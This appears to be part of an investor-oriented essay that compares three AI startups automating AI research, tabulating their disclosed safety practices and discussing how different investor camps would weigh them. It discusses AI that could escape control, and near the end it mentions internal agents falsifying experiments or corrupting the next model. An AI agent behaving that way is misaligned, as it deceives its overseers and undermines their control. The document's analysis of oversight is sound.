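| Ability | Claimed: AI that finds its own limits and rewrites its own code, May 2026. Shown: an earlier self-editing agent, in a 2025 paper | Claimed: training environments to automate all work, starting with software, April 2025 | Claimed: agents that improve the company's models and infrastructure, December 2026 |
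| Distance from the frontier | Claimed: $410 million cloud contract, 2026; fewer than 30 staff and no product, May 2026 | Claimed: trained no models but supplied leading laboratories, 2025–26 | Claimed: experiments on the scale of much larger organisations, without figures, December 2026 |
| Recipients | Not found: Clune's essay, 2026 | Claimed: leading AI laboratories, 2025–26 | Claimed: early results shared with a few unnamed companies, December 2026 |
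| Threshold and halt | Not found: Clune's essay, 2026 | Open, December 2026 | Not found: Dean's post, December 2026 |
| Outside testing | Not found: Clune's essay, 2026 | Open, December 2026 | Not found: Dean's post, December 2026 |
| Internal agents | Not found: Clune's essay, 2026 | Open, December 2026 | Claimed: control over how changes are written and where experiments run. Not found: who reviews the changes. Both December 2026 |
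| Power over the chief executive | Open, December 2026 | Open, December 2026 | Claimed: public benefit corporation. Not found: voting rights. Both December 2026 |
| Sale or listing | Open, December 2026 | Claimed: Google completed a deal for the staff, September 2026. Shown: a founder lists Google DeepMind as his employer from August 2026 | Not found: Dean's post, December 2026 |
| Record | Claimed: will "prioritize safety and alignment", 2026, with no date or measure to check | Claimed: no promise to go slowly, April 2025 | Claimed: plans to give away some innovations, 2026; too early to check |

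The information about Recursive's staff and lack of a product comes from The Next Web. GV is the source for its plan, and Clune is the source for its promise about safety. Dean gave most of the answers for Discovery Loop.

Only two answers are marked "shown", and neither is about safety. The companies have told outsiders much more about what they hope to build than about what would make them stop. This is partly because they are young. A team of 30 with no product may reasonably not have published a safety framework, and it could have careful rules it hasn't described. But the large developers have had years to start publishing how much of their research is done by AI, and Sarma and colleagues found that they also disclose very little about it.

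Recursive's gaps matter most because its plan is the most ambitious. Clune promises to increase the company's safety work "as needed", but he doesn't say who will decide when it is needed or what they will measure. A recruit could ask him both questions in an interview. Discovery Loop's most important omission is who reviews the changes its agents propose, because the agents are already at work. It also matters which companies have received its early results and whether they got findings, software or a model. Findings alone pose little danger, but if the companies got tools for automating AI research, Discovery Loop has already begun to spread its method.

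The useful questions about Mechanize now concern Google. Whoever holds the company's environments can use them to train more capable models, whatever the founders intended. If Google trains those models, Google DeepMind's safety framework covers them. An investor who wants to know what became of the work should ask who owns the environments and whether the other labs that bought them can keep using them.

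### Why there is no total score

An investor who adds up a company's scores treats good answers as if they could make up for bad ones. A company might have an excellent board and a perfect record but still let its agents change the next model's training without review. If it scored 9 out of 10 on eight questions and 0 on that one, it would average 8, but the 0 would still be a reason not to invest.

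Some of the questions also ask for probabilities that must be multiplied together. Suppose one company has a 50% chance of building AI that could escape control, and its safeguards would then fail 2% of the time. Another has a 5% chance of building such AI, but its safeguards would fail 20% of the time. The risk is 1% in both cases. If both companies then got much more computing power, the first company's chance of building such AI might rise from 50% to 60% and the second's from 5% to 30%. Their risks would become 1.2% and 6%. A ranking based on safeguards alone would have rated the second company as worse from the start, and one based on computing power alone would have rated it as better, but neither would have shown how quickly its risk could rise.

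The marks in the table also describe the available evidence rather than how safe a company is. If "not found" counted as zero, a company could raise its score by publishing a policy it didn't intend to follow, and a careful company that published nothing would stay at the bottom. Weighting the marks would also require taking a position on what the three camps disagree about.

### How the three camps would read the table

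Someone who follows Tallinn's policy would care most about how near the company is to the frontier, how easily it could replace their money and when they could sell their stake. They could ask for any missing answers before signing. If the company refused, they might still take a small share of an oversubscribed round, since declining would probably change little. But they should then keep their name off the announcement, because a well-known backer can attract recruits who don't know the company refused to answer. They should also ask for the right to sell early, since a stake they can't sell until 2032 won't help if AI becomes dangerous in 2028.

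Wei Dai and others who refuse to invest would put the burden of proof on the company. They would probably turn down Recursive or Discovery Loop just for the missing rule for stopping. Many would turn down Recursive on the first row alone, since a good safety framework wouldn't change what the company is trying to build. A better table could still affect what they do next. They might campaign first against the company that sells its method most widely, or advise a friend with two job offers to take the one with better supervision.

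An accelerationist would count some of the same entries as advantages, because rapid progress towards automated research brings cures and prosperity closer, and sharing the method widely lets more people benefit. A missing threshold would worry them much less, since a badly chosen one could delay those benefits without making anyone safer. But accelerationists can still support safeguards. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, so he should be willing to accept a rule for stopping if someone showed that it would do comparable good.

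Investors who plan to give their profits away, accelerationists, and people who refuse to invest all have reasons to want better answers about the AI agents a startup uses internally. An agent that falsifies an experiment wastes the investors' money and delays the cures that accelerationists hope for. It may also corrupt the next model, as people who refuse to invest fear. A startup could tell its investors who reviews its agents' changes, and how quickly staff can stop the agents, without revealing its method to competitors.
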